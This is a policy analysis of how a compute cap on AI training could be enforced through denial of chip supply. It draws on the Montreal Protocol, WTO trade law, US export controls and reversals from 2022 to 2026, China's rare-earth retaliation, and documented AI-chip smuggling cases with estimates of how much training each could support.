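The treaty's members also gave violators time to comply. Russia was still in breach in 1996, and the other members recommended international aid to help it stop producing CFCs. A few more years of Russian production delayed the recovery of the ozone layer but did not prevent it. If the danger is a single misaligned superintelligence, members of a compute cap cannot wait several years for a violator to comply.

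In 1997 members agreed to require licences for all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, which would let governments compare their records. They rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system. Licensing became easier to enforce as the legal trade shrank, because smugglers had fewer legal shipments to hide illegal ones among. The legal trade in AI chips would continue under a cap, so smugglers would still be able to hide illegal shipments in it.

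CFCs are easier to detect than forbidden training runs. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman list a rise in CFC-11 emissions from China among the treaty's recent problems. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan. China had been due to end production by 2010, and the scientists detected the violation without entering the country. A training run leaves no such trace in the air, and the developer can copy the model once the run is finished.

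### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid most export bans and require members to treat each other's trade equally. A ban on selling to non-parties appears to break both rules, unless an exception applies. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade permits measures needed to protect human life or health, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The exemption in paragraph 8 would have helped defend the Montreal Protocol in a WTO case, because it makes trade depend on a state's conduct and not simply on its signature. The OECD does not predict how such a case would have ended, and nobody had brought one by 1997.

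The same exception might cover chip denial, but the argument would be harder to win. Scientists broadly agreed that CFCs damage the ozone layer, whereas the danger from large training runs is still in dispute. WTO panels have also refused to call a measure necessary when the government could reasonably have used one that restricted trade less. A non-party could argue that inspecting its data centres would achieve the same goal. The parties would have a better answer if their agreement already allowed chip sales to non-parties that obeyed the cap and let inspectors in.

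Suppliers would more likely rely on Article XXI, the national security exception. It lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including trade in fissionable materials, supplies for a military establishment, and war or another emergency in international relations. The clause on fissionable materials fits nuclear suppliers well. Chip suppliers would have to show a military use or an emergency, which is difficult when the buyer is a peaceful state that refuses to sign.

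In 2019 a WTO panel, ruling on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian transit trade, held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether one exists, and took that position when China complained about American chip controls in December 2022. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the quorum to hear appeals since 2019, so a government that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing. Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop a determined coalition, though it may give a state denied chips a respectable reason to retaliate.

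Article XXI also protects action that governments take under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. A Security Council resolution ordering states to withhold chips would give denial a much stronger legal basis, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

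## United States chip controls, country caps and reversals since 2022

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022 without a treaty. Its record is the best evidence so far of how long a supplier country will keep blocking sales its own companies want to make. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences. Officials wanted to slow China's AI development, especially for military use, and to keep American companies in the lead, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). They did not design the rules to enforce a limit on training runs.

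| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for advanced AI chips sold to China |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits that cover more chips, countries and buyers |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion framework, with a worldwide licence requirement |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 in China |
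| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS would not enforce the Diffusion framework |
| July 2025 | Permission to resume H20 sales |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese buyers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licences |
| November 2026 | Formal end of the Diffusion framework, and new rules on rented chips and on sales to five countries |

### Rules aimed at China

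The first rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on its computing speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the H100's data exchange and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, which computes about as fast as the original. A year after the first rule, BIS dropped the data-exchange test. It also extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies with Chinese headquarters, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* recounts. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the new limits with about 15 per cent of an H100's computing speed.

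A rule can slow a country's developers and still leave them well above a compute cap. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China for a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took four or five times 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed cap, so about two thousand of these chips were enough to exceed it. The H20 was a much greater handicap, but a state could partly make up for it by buying more. A 100-day run at 10²⁷ FLOP requires 116,000 H100s, or about 775,000 H20s if a developer can keep that many working together.

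### The AI Diffusion framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It is the closest any government has come to making chip supply conditional worldwide. The framework required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and the terms depended on where the buyer was and where its parent company was headquartered.

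The first of its three groups was the United States and 18 allies, whose companies could buy chips almost freely. This group included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make most of the chips, memory and machines that a denial policy has to control. China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other countries faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025), received a national quota.

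BIS measured the quota in total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import up to 790 million points between 2025 and 2027, or just under 50,000 H100s. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), officials would presume approval until a country had used up its quota, then refuse all further applications. BIS set up a public dashboard (BIS, 2025) to count licensed exports against each quota.

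The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists three other ways to import more chips: an exemption for orders of up to 1,700 chips, a doubled quota for governments that signed an arrangement with the United States, and a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years for companies that met strict security standards. The table shows what a single developer could do with each quantity, again assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation.

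| Route for a middle-group country | H100s | FLOP in 100 days | Time to exceed 10²⁵ | Time to exceed 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year | 1,700 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 68 days | 19 years |
| National quota | 50,000 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 56 hours | 231 days |
| Doubled quota | 100,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 28 hours | 116 days |
| One approved company | 320,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 9 hours | 36 days |

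Even with 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 H100s would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The national quota would therefore have been far too large to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. A state would have needed almost eight months to reach a cap of 10²⁷, provided it owned no other chips and could put the whole quota in one place.

Imports under the exemption for small orders could have exceeded the national quota. The exemption's limit applied to each buyer and reset every year, so thirty universities and companies could together have imported 51,000 chips a year without using any of the quota. Sellers had to ship directly to the final user, and the exemption did not allow users to pass chips on to each other within the country, but BIS would have needed inspectors to find out whether they did. The White House expected most orders to fall under the exemption.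 Having one is reasonable, since universities and hospitals should not have to wait for a licence to buy a few servers.

To get a doubled quota, governments had to promise to align their export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. They did not have to promise to limit anyone's training runs, and neither did the United States, whose government wrote of "keeping frontier training at home". R, as defined earlier, was much lower than under a compute cap, because a state gave up little beyond some freedom to deal with China. A state that signed could have trained a larger model than before.

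The framework did contain a compute threshold. Exporters needed a licence to transfer the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to recipients headquartered outside the first group. According to Perkins Coie, this threshold was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time. The licence requirement covered only transfers of weights, so a Swiss company with enough chips could have trained such a model and kept it without a licence.

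A less conspicuous clause came closer to a compute cap. To buy chips without a licence, companies in the allied group had to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a closed model above the threshold. The United States was using the chip supply to make allied firms deny outsiders training runs above a set size, and a compute cap would need a condition of this kind.

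### Why the framework never took effect

The framework showed many governments that Washington did not count them among its closest allies. It put ten EU members in the first group and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one, although the EU is a single market. The European Commission expressed concern on the day of publication and argued that selling chips to EU members was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) criticized a "two-tiered world order" and described the plan as very unlikely to work, warning that it might have the opposite of its intended effect.

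Some analysts thought the quotas were a useful bargaining tool, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed leverage for deals between countries among the framework's purposes. Anthropic supported the framework in a submission to the government, arguing that American dominance in AI depended on keeping a lead in compute. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted to keep cap-like limits mainly for countries that could overtake the United States, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia (CNAS, 2025).

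Days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. That month Trump visited both Gulf states and agreed on large AI projects there. In November the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for one company in each country. The two governments the think tank most wanted to limit had obtained chips through bilateral deals, without a general quota.

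BIS kept the old text in its regulations for another 18 months. In early 2026 the administration drafted a tiered rule of its own and then dropped it. Reuters reports that this gap allowed data centres to multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them.

The framework's fate says nothing about whether quotas would have made states sign, because no state ever reached one. It does show why states might wait. With V = 15 and R = 10, the earlier model of joining has a break-even leakage of one third. Suppose a state obtains only a tenth of open supply while denial lasts, but thinks there is some chance q that the supplier will soon give up and sell freely. Its expected share is

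0.1 + 0.9q,

which passes one third when q exceeds about 26 per cent. A state that put the odds of a reversal at one in three would do better to stay out, even though denial was stopping nine tenths of its chips. The middle-group states would have had to wait only four months.

The framework was unusually fragile because of its timing. An outgoing administration wrote it and left its successor to begin enforcing it over objections from allies and chipmakers. Because it was a regulation, the successor could abandon it without asking Congress. A treaty obligation would have been harder to abandon, though a president can withdraw from a treaty too.

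### Selling the H20 and the H200

American policy towards China, which every version of the rules placed in the strictest group, changed direction several times in 2025. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales of this kind to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

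In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The US government would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decision to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X with case-by-case review.

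Companies sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published in November 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025. About 31 per cent of the chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

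If China had received all of these chips, they would have been enough for seven simultaneous 100-day runs at 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The United States approved more than that in half a year, while the smuggling took several years, so its licensing is a larger problem than smuggling.

The number of approvals may have depended more on a formula than on a judgement about each buyer. The January rule capped exports to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that this would allow about 890,000 chips, and BIS had approved almost exactly that many by May. Such a limit protects American buyers in a shortage, but it would not suit a compute cap, because the number of chips allowed to a state outside the cap would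 grow whenever American companies bought more.

Very few of the approved H200s reached China. None had arrived by May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House committee that shipments had started but were very small. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. The strict conditions on the approvals may explain part of the delay. Weak demand may also have contributed, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s. The small number of deliveries does not show American resolve, because BIS had already approved far more.

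The payment to the government weakened that resolve further. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, the approved chips would sell for about $27 billion, and the government's quarter would be almost $7 billion. Refusing a sale would cost both the treasury and the chipmakers revenue, which gives officials a direct reason to approve the next licence. A coalition that wanted to charge for permitted sales would do better to pay the money into a common fund, so that no single supplier earned more by licensing more.

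Besides influencing the White House, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign in 2025 against the Gain AI Act, a bill that would have required companies to offer AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Congress removed the bill from that year's defence package. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*.

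### China's counter-denial

China can also withhold materials, since it refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. One day after the chip rules of December 2024, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three other minerals used in electronics and weapons. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, some carmakers and their suppliers in the United States and Europe had to stop production lines.

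The licences gave China something to trade. In May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and in early July it lifted those restrictions after China agreed to allow more rare earth exports. When H20 sales resumed that month, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described them as part of the same bargain over magnets, publicly treating chip controls as negotiable. Other officials had other reasons for selling, so rare earths may not have been the deciding factor.

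The larger clash began on 29 September, when BIS extended the Entity List to every company at least half owned by a listed one. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and the change would have added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths. It also said foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Chinese officials would decide case by case on uses in advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

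Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute when they met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The two sides made roughly the following concessions.

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspended the October rare-earth controls for a year | Suspended the half-ownership rule for a year |
| Suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended port fees on Chinese ships for a year |
| Promised easier licences under the April controls, which stayed in force | Halved a 20 per cent tariff it had linked to the drug fentanyl |

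The chip rules of 2022 to 2024 were not on the list, so China did not get the main denial policy lifted. It did stop a measure to keep listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Any serious denial policy would need such a measure. Trump approved H200 sales to China less than six weeks later. ABC News reports that he and Xi had discussed at their meeting Chinese purchases of American chips, although not Nvidia's most advanced ones.

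Retaliation changes the supplier's calculation from earlier. A supplier that expects to lose 8 from a forbidden training run will refuse a sale that would earn it 6. If the buyer can also withhold minerals worth 3 to the supplier, the supplier loses 9 by refusing (6 + 3) and is better off selling. Even a supplier that believes the run is dangerous may sell, if it considers an immediate loss of the magnets made from those minerals worse than a danger that may be years away.

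Most importers of AI chips supply nothing that the United States, Taiwan or the Netherlands would struggle to replace, so the threat of retaliatory supply cuts comes mainly from China and perhaps a few large energy exporters. Members of a coalition without China could stockpile rare earths and build new refineries before they cut off chips, but the refineries would take years, and China could act first if it saw the preparations. When BIS tightened its rules again in November 2026, Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, immediately asked whether Beijing would retaliate.

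### Does selling keep buyers dependent?

Huang and his allies argue that export controls give the Chinese market to competitors such as Huawei. A former congressman makes this case most fully in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He writes that customers who build on American chips also adopt American software and services, and are hard to win back once they have invested in another system. He also argues that foreign sales pay for research on the next generation of chips. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and he says foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts.

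The argument matters for a compute cap because a threat to cut off chips only works on a state that still needs them. If sales today keep a non-party's own industry small, the share p that it can obtain despite denial will be lower when the members make their threat. A supplier that denies chips for years before a cap exists may have used up its leverage by the time states can join one.

Selling chips to China makes it harder to prevent a forbidden training run. If China had received all the approved chips and then lost a fifth of the remainder every year, it would still have had about 360,000 after four years, enough for three simultaneous 100-day runs at 10²⁷ FLOP. The members could still have threatened to cut off sales, but China would already have had enough chips to ignore the threat. Losing future supply would still matter to Chinese companies that wanted to keep up with foreign competitors,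 but much less to a government planning a single forbidden run.

IAPS adds that once the chips are in China, nobody can reliably control who uses them or for what. It concludes that H200 exports would substantially improve Chinese frontier AI and also help military users whom the rules exclude. During a shortage, each chip that Nvidia sells in China is also one that an American developer cannot buy.

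Huawei's growth is the best statistical evidence for selling American AI chips to China. The company shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall. These figures count chips, not computing power, and Huawei's chips have generally been slower than Nvidia's best, so they overstate how much of Nvidia's supply Huawei replaced. Still, Huawei grew quickly while Nvidia's better chips were almost absent from the Chinese market, as critics of export controls had predicted.

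It is hard to show that more sales would have kept China from developing its own chip industry. China had spent heavily on that industry since well before October 2022, and the United States had shown that it was willing to cut off a Chinese company when it put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. After Washington allowed sales of the H20, China's government discouraged purchases of it. Sales create dependence only if the buyer accepts it, and a government that expects to be denied chips one day has good reason to limit how many its companies buy.

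Unlike Huawei's sales, the licence applications suggest that Chinese demand for Nvidia chips survived the controls, although applications may exceed real orders. Four years after the first controls, suppliers still thought they could sell Chinese customers 3.4 million American chips, about six times what Huawei shipped in half a year. China's companies apparently remained dependent on American chips for longer than their government wanted, and neither country's policy fully determined what they bought.

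The satellite precedent also applies less well to AI chips because Europe already had capable satellite manufacturers in 1998, which could replace American parts with their own. A customer that wanted an AI chip without American technology in 2026 would have to replace a large part of the supply chain described earlier, and most of the companies in it are in countries allied with the United States. Only China has a realistic prospect of doing that. The dependence argument is therefore strongest for China, where sales are also most dangerous, and it gives little reason to relax denial for most importers.

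### From regulation to statute

Congress may make the next reversal harder. The AI Overwatch Act, by Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, and limit remote access to them. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call the updated version permanent. On 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, along with bills on chip tracking and chipmaking tools. The bill was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century.

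The bill gained support after Democrats won both houses in November and after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a customer in Singapore whom investigators suspected of smuggling. These reasons for supporting the denial of chips might not last. The executive branch was also divided. BIS announced its November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and lawyers at WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this unusual wording to mean that agencies had disagreed about issuing it. A coalition that made chip supply depend on a compute cap would rely on the same officials.

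A statute would survive a change of president, and unless Congress included a waiver, a president could not trade it away at a summit without a vote. Trump has repeatedly said that he does not want China to have Blackwells, so for now the ban would mostly write existing policy into law. The ban alone would be a weak way to enforce a cap. A Blackwell computes a little over twice as fast as an H200, so a developer that could still buy H200s could complete the same forbidden run with about twice as many chips or in about twice the time.

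## Smuggling of AI chips and servers

A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would restrict companies that apply for export licences, but not smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. If the top of the interval is right, smugglers supplied most of China's AI compute.

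### How researchers estimate the number

Epoch AI estimated the scale of smuggling in two ways and combined the results. One method tracks chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain. The researchers listed the schemes that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out those known to have failed. The list came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered schemes.

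The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 the researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered, which nobody knows. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote puts the upper limit at 60). If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in known schemes reached China, the total smuggled there would be 600,000 at a discovery rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent and just under 190,000 at 80 per cent.

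The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and prosecutors have yet to prove either in court. The two methods also share evidence, since five smaller cases appear on both lists. Combining their estimates produced a narrower range than either method gave alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for that year is similar, at 169,000, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese dealers largely from CNAS. The CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips.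 The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. Some of those servers may have contained no AI chips, and two countries' trade figures seldom match exactly. But a gap this large on a single route makes the lower half of Epoch AI's range easy to believe.

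Searches of public documents find far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low.

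Nvidia long denied that its chips were being smuggled. Tom's Hardware quotes its claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", and Jensen Huang used to argue that AI servers were too big to smuggle, according to GZERO Media. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. He said the leak was "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang gave no number, so his admission does not narrow the estimates.

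### Five cases and the checks that failed

American prosecutors had brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases by December 2026, and Taiwan had brought at least one. Most of the details given below for five cases are allegations, and the sources report guilty pleas only from one man and his company in Texas.

| Case | Amount | Legal position | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | One man and his company pleaded guilty, two others face charges | The supplier's check on its customer |
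| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Charged | Paperwork about the final user |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Thai firm, at least $510 million of them diverted in a few weeks | Three people charged | Late inspections that dummy servers could fool |
| Taiwan | 74 servers worth about $40 million | Eight or nine people charged | Staff who had reason to approve sales |
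| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Under investigation, denies wrongdoing | Inspections that the customer could block |

The Texas scheme began with a sale inside the United States, which needs no export licence. Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it did no business until October 2024. Then, from a vacant office suite with a fake address, it began ordering H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, Covering Katy reports. Over the next eight months it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of the chips and paid about $53 million. A supplier that had looked into Hao Global should have questioned why a dormant company with an empty office was ordering thousands of AI chips.

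Hsu and others then falsified the shipping papers to hide the boxes' contents and destination. More than $50 million of the money came by wire transfer from China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors also allege that workers for another man, Fanyue Gong, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", in American warehouses. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Gong has not been convicted.

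Greg Lui, who owns the Californian company EarthMade Computer, allegedly relied on false documents about the buyer. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October. He and his partners allegedly shipped servers to Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no licence, and from there to China. They told the American manufacturers that the servers were for permitted users, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. But the money came from two Malaysian shipping companies, which paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). A shipping company has little use for AI servers, so a bank or manufacturer that compared the payments with the paperwork would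 have had good reason to question the sales.

The alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case also prepared for inspectors. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers at the defendants' direction and posed as the final user, and how a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors do not name the manufacturer or the buyer, but the press has identified them as Super Micro and OBON, a Bangkok company. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. He has pleaded not guilty.

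The $510 million that prosecutors cite covers only servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. The buyer purchased $2.5 billion of servers over two years, and prosecutors believe that most of them went to China. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy Super Micro's compliance team. Surveillance cameras later filmed them using a hair dryer to loosen and move serial-number stickers as they prepared some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection.

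Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers were already using this trick, copying serial numbers onto other servers before inspections. When Super Micro audited the warehouse in August 2025, switching on a random sample of the servers would have exposed the dummies.

Inspectors could also have asked where the buyer got its electricity. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that officials complained OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers required. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth in a friendly country were an opportunity, not a "red flag". That is a fair answer if the company is still building, but someone can check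 whether it is. Satellites struggle to find hidden data centres below 10 megawatts, but a 100-megawatt site is ten times that size, and a buyer that claims to have one can give its address.

The Taiwanese case raises doubts about the inspectors. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how they use them and to admit inspectors. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell, often do these inspections. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged managers from Taiwanese firms and from the local branches of international companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, counts nine defendants, including Nvidia and Super Micro employees. Her figure of 130 servers is also higher than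 GZERO Media's 74, perhaps because it includes some that never reached China.

A salesperson who checks a customer's servers has a conflict of interest, because finding a dummy server means losing the customer. Nuclear inspectors do not have this conflict, because the IAEA does not sell reactors. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, Brian Mast of the House Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the company probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

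Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. It joined Nvidia's partner programme in 2023, which gave it early access to new chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of only about 86,000. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the other 50,000 went to China. They could also be in storage or in data centres that the inventory missed.

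Nvidia might have resolved this through inspections, but Megaspeed blocked some of them. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after the chips had been delivered. The US government has since put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, and the Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. A coalition could avoid this kind of stalemate with a rule that a customer that refuses an inspection gets no more chips until it lets the inspectors in.

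Companies sometimes catch smugglers. The Daily Signal describes a complaint against three people who allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies, with China as the real destination. Nvidia and Super Micro alerted the authorities before shipping anything, and the purchase fell through by the end of February 2024. In the separate Super Micro case, the audit came about three months after many of the servers had left.

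### What the smuggled chips could train

Even Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents is 25 times the number needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The table applies the earlier formula, with 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, to that estimate and to the individual cases. It assumes that one developer gathers all the chips in one place and connects them in one network.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to exceed 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
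|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of Lui's alleged orders | 216 | 54 days | 1.5 years | 15 years | 147 years |
| Taiwan's 74 servers | 1,480 | 8 days | 78 days | 2 years | 21 years |
| Texas, from the plea deal | 1,776 | 6.5 days | 65 days | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 111,000 | 2.5 hours | 25 hours | 10 days | 104 days |
| All the servers in the Super Micro case | 141,000 | 2 hours | 20 hours | 8 days | 82 days |
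| Epoch AI's low estimate | 290,000 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 40 days |

The rows for Lui and Taiwan also assume eight chips in each server. Lui's order was for 27 servers with H100s. Stan identifies the chips in the Taiwanese servers as B300s, a newer model, and the price supports this, since those servers cost about $540,000 each, almost twice as much as Lui's. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200, which is in the same Blackwell family as the B300, has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, and the table applies that ratio to the B300. If the Taiwanese servers had contained H100s instead, they would have needed about 20 days to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

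The number of chips in the Texas plea deal is the best-established figure in the table, and those chips would exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. Without the two largest cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, Epoch AI's list totals about 28,000 H100-equivalents, which could still exceed a cap of 10²⁶ in six weeks. They would need almost 14 months to reach 10²⁷, so whether smuggling already threatens the highest proposed caps depends on those two cases and on how much smuggling nobody has discovered.

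Gathering enough chips is an obstacle at the higher caps. Dealers in China told reporters of companies that ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. One such order would be enough for a 100-day run at 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas a run at 10²⁷ would take more than 400 such orders. According to Bloomberg's investigation, operators in western China were building data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, almost exactly the number of H100s needed for the larger run, but planned to spread the processors over dozens of sites. A government determined to break the cap could requisition chips from private owners and move them, though this would take months and other governments might notice. With only a tenth of the chips in Epoch AI's low estimate, it could still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 days.

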